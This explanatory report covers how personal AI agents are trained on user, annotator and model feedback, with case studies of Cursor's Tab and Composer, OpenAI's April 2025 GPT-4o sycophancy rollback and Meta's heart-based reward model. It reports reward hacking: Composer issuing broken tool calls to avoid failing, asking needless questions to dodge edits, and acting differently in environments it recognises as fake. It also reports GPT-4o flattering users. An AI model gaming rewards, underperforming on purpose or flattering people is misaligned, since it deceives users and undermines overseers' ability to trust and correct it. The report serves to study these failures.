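# Training personal AI agents on user feedback, human feedback and outputs from copies of themselves

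## What is trained, and who gives the feedback

A personal AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a browser, an email account and a calendar to act for one user over many sessions. To adapt it to that user, its developers need feedback on which of its actions were good. The feedback can come from the user, other people or copies of the agent. Training reinforces the actions that were judged good, even when the judgment was wrong, so the result depends a good deal on who judges the actions and what they can see.

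Take one request. A user asks her agent to get her to a conference in Lyon by Tuesday noon and home on Friday, with a hotel near the venue, for under 600 euros, and to tell the organisers when she will arrive. The agent searches, books a train and a hotel, and drafts the email. The trip might leave all of these signals behind:

| Signal | Who gives it | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| "Great, thanks" | the user | the agent's summary of the trip |
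| She moves the Friday train and keeps the hotel | the user | the itinerary and her own plans |
| She deletes half of the email before sending it | the user | the draft |
| She says nothing | the user | perhaps nothing at all |
| Three weeks later she complains that the hotel was 40 minutes from the venue | the user | the trip itself |
| An annotator prefers this transcript to another version of the trip | another person | the transcript and a rating guide |
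| A stranger gives a thumbs-down to a similar booking | another person | the stranger's own trip |
| A second instance of the model scores the booking 8 out of 10 | a copy | the request, the agent's steps, the search results |

A program could also check whether the total stayed under 600 euros, but it couldn't check whether she liked the hotel. Where such checks are possible, other kinds of feedback are rarely better.

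### The user, other people and copies

User feedback is any signal from the person whom the agent serves, whether explicit (a thumbs-up, a correction) or implicit (an edit she keeps, a silence). It can reflect reasons that only she knows. Developers can collect it for almost no money, but giving it takes time, and most people don't bother. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, asked users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for a star rating after each piece of work. Across 36,000 sessions from 15,000 people, users rated about 5% of interactions, and only 12.75% of users gave ratings in more than one session. At that rate, an agent would take a long time to learn one person's taste from star ratings alone.

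Written comments give more information, but often too little to act on. People interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) described falling back on instructions like "Improve the flow". Edits and silence take no extra effort from the user, but someone has to interpret them. For example, a user may have changed the train the agent booked because the agent chose badly, or because a meeting ran over.

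Users also can't judge results they can't see. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small agents every night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. One experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the simulated customer sees the conversation but not the database the agent is supposed to change. A separate model interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Because the customers were simulated, 80% isn't an estimate for real people, but the same problem can arise with them because their reactions can't reflect information they never had.

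Third-party human feedback means ratings or comparisons from people other than the user, usually paid annotators or other users. Developers' budgets limit how much they can buy, and they can't afford much expert work. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives the cost of human feedback and the difficulty of scaling it as reasons to turn to signals that models generate themselves. An annotator knows nothing about the user's Friday, but can spend twenty minutes on the Lyon transcript and look up the hotel on a map, which the user may never do.

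In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) extracted complaints and corrections from real chats and had a model judge whether each one would apply to every user who asked the same question. Only 47.9% did, according to the model. The rest included cases like a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan. Developers of a general assistant would discard such user-specific feedback, which is what a personal agent needs most.

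A copy is another instance of the agent with the same weights, or an earlier or later version of it. A variant comes from the same base model but has a different prompt or different fine-tuning. Either can serve as a judge, a language model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. A copy needs only computing time, can run at any hour and can read the whole log, including search results that the user never opens. However, it tends to miss what the agent missed.

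Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint in the prompt. On real chats, including the complaint raised the share of repaired answers from 70% to 89% for Gemini-3-Flash, and from 26% to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. For the cases where only the revision with the complaint fixed the fault, they asked a stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, to pick the better revision without seeing the complaint. It picked the repaired answer in 34% of cases for Gemini-3-Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B.

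Those percentages are uncertain because a model also decided what counted as repaired, and on real chats it agreed poorly with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On answers with deliberately planted errors, agreement was good (kappa was 0.81), and the judge chose correctly in 55% and 81% of cases. In a further test, closer to the situation of a copy, Gemini-3-Flash judged Qwen's revisions. It was right 87.7% of the time on faults it could repair unaided and 72.2% of the time on faults for which it had needed the hint.

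### Weights and memory

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and on the text in its prompt. What the agent learns from the Lyon trip can go into either the weights or the prompt.

Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, and for a personal agent that would mean storing a complete model for every user. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids this. It freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to some of the model's matrices. If $W$ is a weight matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted model uses

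$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is a small number such as 8. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 that means 65,536 numbers in place of 16.8 million, about 0.4%. One base model can then serve everybody and load a different adapter for each user. Kongsilp's agents worked along these lines: each night's training touched only a rank-8 adapter on the top eight layers, and the next morning the agent started work with it.

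Written memory doesn't change the model's weights. The agent writes a note ("no trains before 8, hotel within walking distance"), and the software around it adds the note to the prompt at the next session. Li writes in *User as Engram* that most personalisation today keeps a user's facts outside the weights in this way, and that the standard way to put them into the weights is a per-user LoRA adapter. Hornstein, in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, mentions ChatGPT's memory for details about its users and the "auto memory" in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes notes on preferences and feedback. A user can read such a note and delete a single line, whereas she can't read an adapter and can only delete all of it.

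People disagree about whether an agent can learn enough from text, without changes to its weights. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh argues that piling up raw experience doesn't scale, and that people learn by compressing experience, which helps them to generalise. He also sets out the opposing view, that nothing has to go back into the weights if the context window (the text a model can take in at once) grows long enough to hold six months on the job. A note would probably be enough for the Lyon trip, but it's harder to see what note would make an agent good at negotiating refunds.

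### From a judgement to a change in the weights

Write $x$ for the situation (the request and everything the agent has read so far), $y$ for an answer or action, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces $y$ in situation $x$. This rule $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the number that training tries to raise, and the objective is its average,

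$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right],$$

where $D$ is the collection of situations and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over situations from $D$ and answers from the policy. Nobody can differentiate a thumbs-up, but there is no need to. The policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

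where $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which to change the weights so that a quantity rises fastest. In words: sample an answer, get its reward, and shift the weights so as to make that answer more probable, in proportion to the reward. In practice developers replace $r$ with an advantage $A(x,y)$, the reward minus what the policy usually earns in that situation. Suppose the agent proposes two itineraries, and the user accepts one (reward 1) and rejects the other (reward 0). The average is 0.5, so the update pushes the accepted one up with a weight of 0.5 and the rejected one down by as much.

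Annotators usually compare answers, because people find that easier than grading. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, turns comparisons into rewards by assuming that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. A reward model $r_\phi$ is a network with weights $\phi$ that developers fit to many raters' choices by minimising $-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ is the other one. It can then score answers that no person has looked at. The formula uses the same $r$ for every rater, so when raters want different things, training moves the model towards a compromise between their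 preferences.

Those raters compared answers from a particular model, and far away from such answers the reward model's scores are guesswork. Developers therefore usually charge the policy for leaving its starting point $\pi_0$. For each situation they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\right].$$

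The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi_\theta$ moves to answers that $\pi_0$ rarely gave; $\beta$ sets the price. The best policy under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ there to make the probabilities sum to one. If two itineraries start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0, then with $\beta = 1$ the better one ends up at 73%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ at over 99.99%. A low price lets the policy follow the reward nearly all the way, including wherever the reward is wrong.

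Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use the reward model. Solving the last formula for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ plus a term that doesn't depend on $y$. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels that term. This leaves a loss that developers can minimise directly on a fixed set of pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Scoring every answer is easy when a program or a copy of the agent supplies the rewards, but a user planning a trip to Lyon will take only one trip and won't review eight plans for it.

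### Why it matters whose answers the agent trains on

The policy gradient averages over answers from the current policy, and data drawn from that policy is called on-policy. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, point out that every update makes earlier interactions stale for estimating the gradient, which is why the code editor Cursor repeats deployment and data collection in a cycle of about two hours.

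On-policy training also seems to do less damage to what a model already knew. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, science questions and tool use, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates answers from elsewhere. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved far more of the old skills. How much a model forgot depended on its KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a toy image task. Reinforcement learning probably moves the model in small steps because the model samples its own answers and can only reinforce what it already sometimes does. In the toy task, imitating answers chosen to stay as close as possible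 to the old policy worked even better than reinforcement learning, so staying close to that policy appears to be what preserves old skills.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same gap between the two methods. In most of their settings, the explicit KL penalty contributed little to it. Training on correct answers sampled once from the starting model wasn't enough to prevent forgetting, but sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially. Nightly batches might therefore be enough for a personal agent. However, both groups used models of at most 8 billion parameters and tasks with a clear criterion of success, and a user's reactions are a much noisier reward.

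### Reward hacking, sycophancy and drift

Reward hacking means getting a higher reward in a way the reward's designers did not want. For example, if a copy of the agent gives points whenever the log contains a booking confirmation, the agent can learn to write the confirmation without making the booking.

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. For example, a user travelling to Lyon may find a cheap connection and ask whether nine minutes is enough to change stations in Paris. An agent rewarded for her thumbs-up may say yes even though it isn't. If the designers wanted her to reach Lyon, this is also reward hacking, because the agent earns the reward without doing what they intended.

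Drift is a gradual, unintended change in behaviour over rounds of training or memory updates. When Kongsilp let the agents judge their own work, the agents improved and then got worse, both over two weeks and over a simulated year. Model collapse is a related but more drastic problem in which each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output and loses variety.

### Learning after release

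The training methods predate personal AI agents. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a reward model on people's comparisons of short video clips, and used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI then applied this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language models. Its InstructGPT paper of early 2022 reported that labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The feedback came from annotators, and the developers froze the weights before release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that praise in a chat has no effect on a deployed model's weights, and describes this as an advantage because bad actors could otherwise easily teach a model to be racist.

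Behdin and colleagues call this pattern "train-then-fix" and argue against it. They claim that the best agents never stop learning in what they call measurable deployment, where the world is too complicated for the agent ever to reach the best policy but a reward signal keeps arriving. Outside conditions change, people's goals change, cases turn up that training didn't cover, and the agent's own actions alter what comes next, as when repeated recommendations shift a user's taste. One of their examples is the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose system for matching drivers with riders learned from live results and increased revenue by over $30 million a year.

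A safety objection to training during use is that developers can thoroughly test a fixed policy before anyone uses it. Behdin and colleagues answer that a fixed policy gets worse as the world changes and then needs human intervention, which has its own risks. That is a fair answer, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* raises a problem it doesn't resolve: after six months of updates, the weights in use are no longer the ones anyone evaluated. Behdin and colleagues also limit their position to trustworthy signals. Lyft's records show whether a driver completed a ride. No comparable record shows whether the Lyon trip went well, and a polite user may say it did even if it didn't.

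By late 2026, some products and a number of startups were using learning from use. Cursor is one example, and OpenClaw-RL, which updates an agent from one user's replies, is another. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) proposed "continual learning as a service" for deployed agents. Inc. Russia reported in November that Trajectory, an 18-person company whose clients include Nvidia and the legal AI company Harvey, had raised $45 million to sell automatic retraining of open models on feedback from its clients' applications. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the founders of another startup, Engram, say they train a separate model for each team, mostly with adapters. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and both concern workplaces, where many people give feedback on the same tasks, whereas an adapter for one traveller has far less feedback to learn from.

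## Cursor: learning from accepted and rejected code

A code editor can record whether programmers accept a line of AI-written code, delete it, or leave it in place for months. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI models, says it has trained two systems on such records: Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit, and Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and changes code on request. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had acquired it, and according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), the editor took the name Grok Build on 30 November. The performance figures for both systems come from Cursor, which published them without sample sizes or margins of error.

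### Tab and the 25% threshold

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to over 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes the code so far doesn't contain enough information to predict what the programmer will do next, so Tab has to learn when to show nothing.

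One solution is a separate filter. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) mentions one that Parth Thakkar found in GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, in 2022. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing when the score was below 15%. Cursor instead used the policy gradient to change the Tab model itself, so that one model learns both what to suggest and when to suggest nothing.

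In the simplified reward that Cursor published, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The average reward is above zero exactly when $p$ is above 25%. Showing the suggestion gives an average reward of 0.15 when $p$ is 40% and $-0.15$ when $p$ is 10%. For any threshold $t$, a reward of $1-t$ for an acceptance and $-t$ for a rejection gives an average of $p-t$. The model never has to output an estimate of $p$. Training makes suggestions more likely in situations where their average reward is positive and less likely elsewhere. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, since it also depends on the size of a suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

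Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new version and collect on-policy data for the next update. GitHub takes a more conventional approach to its comparable feature. It trains dozens of candidate models a month, evaluates them through offline tests and internal use, and then tries the most promising ones on a small share of real requests.

The Tab model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted by fewer unwanted ones. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30 (Cursor doesn't give the real rate), the new model would show 79, and programmers would still accept about 30 but reject about 49 instead of 70.

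The accept rate is also very close to what the reward measures, so its rise is mostly evidence that the training worked as designed, and weaker evidence that the accepted code was good. Acceptance depends on the programmer too. Cursor found in its usage data that beginners accept Tab's suggestions more readily than experienced programmers do, but that experienced programmers accept code written by agents more readily than beginners do.

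RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to copy Cursor's method in the open-source assistant Continue, which records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Each request produces one suggestion and one reaction, so the developers couldn't use GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. They also had too few real users, so they had the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 score completions from 0 to 10 instead. Training raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. But DeepSeek-V3.1 was also the judge in the final test, so some of that gain may come from the model learning what DeepSeek-V3.1 scores highly, and the experiment can't confirm Cursor's results with people.

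### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that these environments have one big gap, because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can also sometimes tell that an environment is fake, and then behaves differently than it does in production. Training on live sessions with real users avoids both problems.

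In March 2026 Cursor described how it turns these sessions into a new version of Composer:

1. The editor records how users respond to Composer's work.
2. Cursor's servers collect billions of tokens of interactions with the current version and convert the responses into rewards.
3. The training software calculates how to change the weights, all of them, and updates the model.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites to see whether anything has become significantly worse.
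5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users, and the cycle can start again.

The whole process takes about five hours, so the data comes from the version being trained or one very close to it. The rewards are still noisy, and each update needs a large batch of interactions to make progress.

Cursor hasn't published the reward formula, but *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) explains how the company judges users' reactions when it compares versions of the software around the model. Cursor measures a "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's changes that are still in the user's code after a fixed time. A language model also reads the user's replies for signs of satisfaction. The agent probably did its job if the user moves on to the next feature, and probably didn't if the user pastes in an error trace.

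The main test suite in step 4 is CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks. The test suite must stay out of the training data, which is difficult for a company that trains on code. In *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the announcement of a later model, Cursor disclosed that it had accidentally trained the model on an old copy of its own codebase, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench.

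Cursor evaluated the live training on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users. Edits persisted in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. The first two gains are small. For example, if 80% of edits had persisted before, a relative increase of 2.28% would bring that to 81.8%. The persistence figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent edited, because an agent can raise it by avoiding difficult edits, as Composer learned to do during training.

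### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Cursor has described two cases of reward hacking in Composer's live training. In both, Composer avoided a bad reward by not completing the work.

To read a file or run a command, Composer writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that other software carries out. If the call is invalid, nothing useful happens. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls before training, so Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

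An example with invented numbers shows why training encouraged broken calls on hard tasks. Suppose success gets a reward of 1, failure gets −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of solving a hard task. A proper attempt then gets 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A broken call is discarded and has no effect on training, which amounts to a reward of 0. Discarded examples can't reinforce broken calls directly, but each failure makes a proper attempt less probable in similar situations. Because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, other outputs, including broken calls, become more probable, and training never made broken calls less probable again. On an easy task with a 90% chance of success, a proper attempt gets 0.8 on average, so there was no such pressure.

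Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, even an attempt with a 20% chance of success is worth making. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they noticed the problem. Cursor has alerts that could reveal a similar one. Heule and Katz describe monitoring that compares tool-call errors with the usual rate for each tool and each model.

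In the second hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't lose anything for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request really is ambiguous, and a good reward would favour an edit over a question only when the edit is likely to be right. Tab's reward has this property, since showing nothing earns 0 but a suggestion that the programmer will probably accept earns more.

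A "quirk" in Composer's reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. Jackson and colleagues don't explain the quirk, but a simple reward that penalises bad edits and gives nothing for good ones has the same fault. The table compares this reward with one that gives credit for good edits.

| Chance that the edit is good | Average reward for editing (good 1, bad −1) | Average reward for editing (good 0, bad −1) | Reward for asking |
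|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.9 | −0.05 | 0 |

When good edits get a reward of 1, asking is better at 40% and editing is better at 70% and 95%. When they get 0, asking is better in every row, so training keeps pushing Composer to ask questions even when it would almost certainly write a good edit. A reward based on the average survival rate of edits could cause a similar problem, because skipping the remaining edit that is least likely to survive raises the average.

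Cursor's engineers caught this problem through monitoring. They reported that editing rates would have fallen steeply if they had left it alone, and they changed the reward function to stabilise those rates. They haven't published the change. In the faulty version in the table, subtracting 0.2 from the reward for each question would be enough to restore a threshold, since editing would then be the better choice whenever the edit had more than an 80% chance of being good.

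### Do real users make reward hacking easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit a fault anywhere between data collection and the reward calculation. However, they argue that hacks are also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will react when it doesn't work, so each attempted hack helps developers find a fault in the training system.

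Users could notice both of Composer's hacks, because the agent either left the work undone or asked an unnecessary question. The reward penalised neither, however annoyed users may have been, so training kept reinforcing both until engineers stepped in. A falling edit rate alerted them to the unnecessary questions.

Engineers can do that kind of monitoring in a simulation too. During Composer 2's simulated training, the Cursor Research Team saw the model start to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or ignore every tool except the terminal, so the team added rewards to correct such habits. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes cleverer hacks on artificial tasks, including one in which the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Automated monitoring tools helped the company find these hacks without user complaints. Real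 users probably provide extra evidence, but someone still has to examine it to find the problems.

Users also can't object to a fault they haven't noticed. If an edit works but leaves a security hole, the programmer may keep it for months, and it counts as a success in the Keep Rate. Composer usually received its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is too soon for many faults to appear. Training could therefore make code more convincing on a quick read without making it more correct, and both of Cursor's live quality measures would go up. Programmers do at least run their code, whereas people can approve of a chatbot's answer without testing it.

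Cursor's argument depends on the reward capturing what users want. If it does, raising the reward improves the model by definition. The two hacks happened because the reward didn't capture this, so the argument gives little reassurance about failures nobody has noticed yet.

Cursor expects agents to work in the background for hours, after which the user judges a finished result. These judgements would be less frequent but may be clearer. They would also make it harder to tell which step caused a bad result, because one faulty tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a way to correct a mistake at the point where it occurs. It inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, into the text the model has read, then trains the model without the hint to match the probabilities it gives with the hint. This is a form of distillation, in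 which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. Here, the model being imitated is a copy that sees the hint. Cursor presents the method as part of its reinforcement learning and reports no separate results from live sessions.

### One model for everyone

Tab and Composer learn from their users as a group and don't adapt to each one. When a programmer rejects a suggestion, the shared model changes very slightly for everyone, so the model she uses reflects almost entirely what other people accepted and rejected. For a personal agent, most of these choices would count as third-party feedback.

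Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows the company to train on code, prompts and editor actions when a user turns off "Privacy Mode". When the mode is on, Cursor promises not to train on customer data, according to the September 2026 version of its terms saved by ConductAtlas. Companies with confidential code have the strongest reason to keep Privacy Mode on, so their habits are probably underrepresented in the training data.

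In March 2026 Cursor was exploring ways to tailor Composer to single organisations or types of work, reasoning that live training can draw its data from the people the model is meant to serve. GitHub had already tried models for single organisations, offering business customers fine-tuned Copilot models in a limited beta. Cursor's announcements of Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5 don't mention the plan. The company has meanwhile used its data for a broader purpose. It trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceX's AI division, using trillions of tokens of Cursor data that included developers' interactions with agents, and released the model in July. By November, the models menu on Cursor's website listed Grok but no longer listed Composer.

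A version for one organisation would also learn more slowly, because a firm with a few hundred programmers would take far longer than five hours to produce the billions of tokens that Composer's live training used in each cycle.

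## ChatGPT and Meta AI: users' reactions as a reward

ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can put a heart on a message. These reactions are weaker evidence of quality than accepted code, because people usually react to advice before they follow it. In 2025 OpenAI and Meta each described using these reactions as a reward. OpenAI had to withdraw the resulting model within a week. Meta's researchers compared three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the hearts had in training.

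### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT users were talking to. Developers tested many small changes to the training separately, combined them in one model and evaluated that model before release. The training started with examples of good answers and continued with reinforcement learning on several rewards at once. The rewards measured whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave) and whether users liked them.

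The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had apparently never used this data this way, despite collecting it for years. But OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs data as a normal part of training, so perhaps only the separate reward was new.

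Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. They covered maths, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.
- Expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release, were less happy. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

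The A/B tests were unlikely to reveal the problem because they measured thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups would do well on them whether or not its answers were good. As a test of Tab, Cursor's accept rate has the same weakness. The testers' complaint was vague, but it deserved more weight than it got because it didn't depend on whether users were pleased. The safety evaluations that could block a launch didn't help, because they mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might do with the model.

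OpenAI decided to launch because of the positive reactions from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

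OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer and more careful account on 2 May, it gave an early assessment that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believes the combination weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. The account doesn't include an experiment that removes one change at a time, so we can't tell from it how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data.

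OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would:

- add sycophancy tests to the launch process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let volunteers try some models early;
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

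In its first statement, OpenAI had already promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in feedback and to let users choose between several default personalities. That choice would help users who want blunt criticism, but others could choose the personality that flatters them most.

### How an added reward can change which answer wins

An invented example shows how a new reward can outweigh an old one. A user asks whether she should put her savings into a friend's restaurant. An honest answer explains that she could lose the money, and a flattering one praises her courage. Suppose the primary reward gives the honest answer 1.0 and the flattering one 0.6, while a reward for user approval gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If training adds the approval reward with weight $w$, the totals are

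$$R_{\text{honest}} = 1.0 + 0.2w, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6 + 0.9w.$$

The flattering answer scores higher when $0.7w$ is greater than 0.4, or when $w$ is above about 0.57. At that point, the primary reward still has the larger weight, 1.

Flattery becomes more common well before $w$ reaches 0.57. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and training applies a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta = 0.1$ for moving away from that starting point. The last column of the table shows the resulting probabilities under the best policy. The approval reward has a weight of 0.4 here, and the "other change" is any further change that happens to favour flattering answers by 0.2.

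| What training rewards | Honest answer | Flattering answer | How often the model flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2% |
| Primary reward and approval | 1.08 | 0.96 | 23% |
| Primary reward and the other change | 1.00 | 0.80 | 12% |
| All of them | 1.08 | 1.16 | 69% |

If developers tested each change separately, the honest answer would still win in both tests, but with the two changes together, the model flatters the user more than two thirds of the time. OpenAI hasn't published its rewards or their weights, so the example shows only that OpenAI's explanation is possible.

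The example also suggests why many test results could look fine. When someone asks for a working Python function, the correct answer probably scores higher on both rewards, so it also scores higher overall, however much weight approval gets. The two rewards conflict mainly when the user would rather hear something other than the correct answer, and a test suite full of maths and coding has few such cases.

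### Hearts on Meta AI

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) deliberately varied the weight given to users' reactions. They argue that paid annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not want what ordinary users want.

They first looked for a reaction that correlates with long-term use. When the share of hearts in a new user's first-day reactions was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher. For the same difference in the share of thumbs-ups, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-downs they were 7% lower. These are only correlations. People who like the chatbot anyway may both give more hearts and stay longer.

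Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, but Meta could pool the reactions of all its users. Han and colleagues collected a million examples, oversampling messages with hearts so that they made up 10% of the total. They then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to predict whether a message would get a heart. They call this reward model P[Love]. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scores the one with a heart higher about 85% of the time.

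Han and colleagues knew of two faults in P[Love] before they trained a chatbot with it. It was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and it gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the data hardly helped with the second fault, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it.

To test whether P[Love] could predict real users' reactions, the researchers calculated the average score of each of ten past versions of Meta's chat model on the same 10,000 prompts. They compared these scores with the change in the rate of hearts when Meta had tried each version on live users. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would mean that all the points lie on a straight line. However, Meta hadn't trained any of the ten versions to get hearts, and a correlation like this can break down once a model is trained to raise the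 score.

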